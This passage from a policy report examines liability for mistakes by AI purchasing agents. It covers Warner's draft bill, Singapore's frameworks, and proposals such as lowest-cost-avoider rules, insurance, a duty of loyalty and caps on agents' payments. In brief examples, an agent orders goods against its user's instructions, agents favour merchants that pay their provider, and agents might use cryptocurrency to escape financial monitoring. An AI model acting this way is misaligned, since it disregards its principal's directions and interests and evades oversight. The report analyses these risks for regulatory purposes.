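Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service. The version Warner introduced has the same main features, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Ordering a shirt against the user's instructions would breach the duty to follow directions, but it is less clear what remedy the user would have. The draft lets users complain to the FTC, which could impose fines, but it doesn't give them a right to sue. It holds a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so the consequences of a single bad purchase are uncertain.

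The draft gives the user a right to see the records, but not the shop or the bank. It also makes an exception for records that the user has told the agent to delete. A user could approve an action, have the agent delete the record, and later deny the approval.

NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist. The protocols or standards would cover limited and revocable delegation credentials, checks of an agent's identity and registration, real-time revocation, and auditable records. They would also apply to consumers' agents, which NIST's current identity project leaves for later.

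Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't establish when an agent can legally bind its user or how losses are divided among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. The bill is also written as if agents will use a separate entrance to each platform, and it doesn't address agents like Comet that work through the user's own browser.

The draft tells the FTC to set up a working group on harm from agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group would develop proposals to protect businesses and the government, but its mandate doesn't mention consumers.

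Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that the bill's prerequisites, such as ways for agents to protect privacy and security, are not yet in place.

According to U.S. Senate records, Warner introduced the bill without cosponsors, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again.

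### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), where "runtime" means while software is running. According to The Next Web, the Know-Your-Agent project run by Visa, Mastercard and Ant International builds on SAFR. If the project succeeds, a customer or bank could more easily find the company behind an agent, but they would still need a rule for deciding whether that company should pay.

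Singapore already has such a rule for some phishing scams, in which criminals trick people into revealing their login details. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks and telecom companies have specific duties, such as sending alerts and blocking suspicious text messages. If the bank failed in its duties, it pays first. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company did not, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

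The framework doesn't cover payments that an agent makes by mistake, but it shows that a regulator can set an order of responsibility in advance, as long as it can specify each company's duties.

### Proposals for dividing the loss

Wagman suggests that one way to settle responsibility before disputes arise is to charge the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If the user wrote "next weekend" on a Friday, the agent could have avoided an expensive mistake by asking which weekend the user meant, so its provider should pay. If the user gave the wrong date, the user should pay. The rule rewards precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent.

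The main objection is that someone has to work out who that party was. That may require records the companies don't have, and a legal dispute over a $45 shirt would cost more than the shirt. General rules for common situations would be cheaper to apply but would sometimes make the wrong party pay.

When card networks introduced chip cards, they made whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could make the provider bear the loss if it sent an order without signed limits, and the shop bear it if it ignored those limits.

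This would settle the original shirt case. It would help less with the holiday, because a chip does only the simple job of checking whether a card is genuine. Software can check whether an agent followed a rule such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", Wagman's example, but not whether a hotel suits a family. Small shops might also have to pay for new systems or accept losses caused by other companies' agents.

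One option is to hold developers liable under product liability law, which makes companies in a supply chain pay for harm from defective products. For agents, this would put the cost on the company that can test and change the model. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will explicitly cover software.

Product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property. The new EU rules add the loss of personal data files, but they exclude purely financial losses, as US courts usually do. Neither would therefore cover a wrong hotel booking unless lawmakers extended the rules. It is also hard to define a defect in an agent that chooses well most of the time. Strict liability for every poor choice might lead providers to make their agents ask for approval constantly or refuse useful tasks.

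An insurer could compensate the family quickly and recover the money from the responsible company later. Wagman expects an insurance market to develop once rules assign the losses, because companies can then price them. An insurer could also charge less for agents with good safeguards.

Insurers need to know how often agents make costly mistakes, but there is little public data on this. Many customers could also lose money at once. If an update makes a popular agent misread dates and 10,000 customers each lose $500, the insurer faces $5 million in claims from a single fault. Ordinary travel insurance works partly because most customers' problems are unrelated.

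An agent's provider may earn money from merchants through fees, advertising or paid placement, and users may not notice how this affects the agent's choices. Wagman compares this to the conflicts of interest of brokers and financial advisers, who must disclose them and act in their clients' interest. Warner's bill would impose a similar duty of loyalty. Davis Wright Tremaine expects this duty to put pressure on providers that depend on advertising, and perhaps to push them toward subscriptions.

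A duty of loyalty doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as booking the wrong weekend. Disloyalty can also be hard to prove. An agent might have chosen a distant hotel because the hotel paid the agent's provider, or because the agent misjudged the distance.

Someone also has to write these rules. Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity and payment formats, since every company benefits when systems are compatible, but badly for liability, because each company involved would prefer someone else to pay.

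Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* proposes limiting what agents can do with money instead of dividing the losses afterwards. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and published the piece in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a staff blog that doesn't represent the Bank's official views.

Most payments pass through a small number of banks and card networks, which already monitor and block transactions to enforce laws on money laundering and sanctions. Denton suggests that regulators could use the same companies to

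- register wallets that agents control,
- cap the value or number of their payments, or restrict their purpose,
- flag unusual activity for review, and
- cut off agents in high-risk situations.

These controls could be loosened if agents turn out to be safer than expected. A cap would also limit any loss, whoever bears it.

Agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid the regulated financial system. Denton argues that most significant economic activity still depends on that system, and that regulators can monitor the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. This monitoring may miss an agent that earns and spends cryptocurrency without converting it.

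Agents that use their principals' credentials are a more immediate problem. A bank can't apply a special cap to an agent's payments if they look like the customer's own, as they did when Operator bought Fowler's eggs. The holiday payments would also pass most of these checks, since the agent stayed within its $5,000 budget and paid ordinary travel companies.
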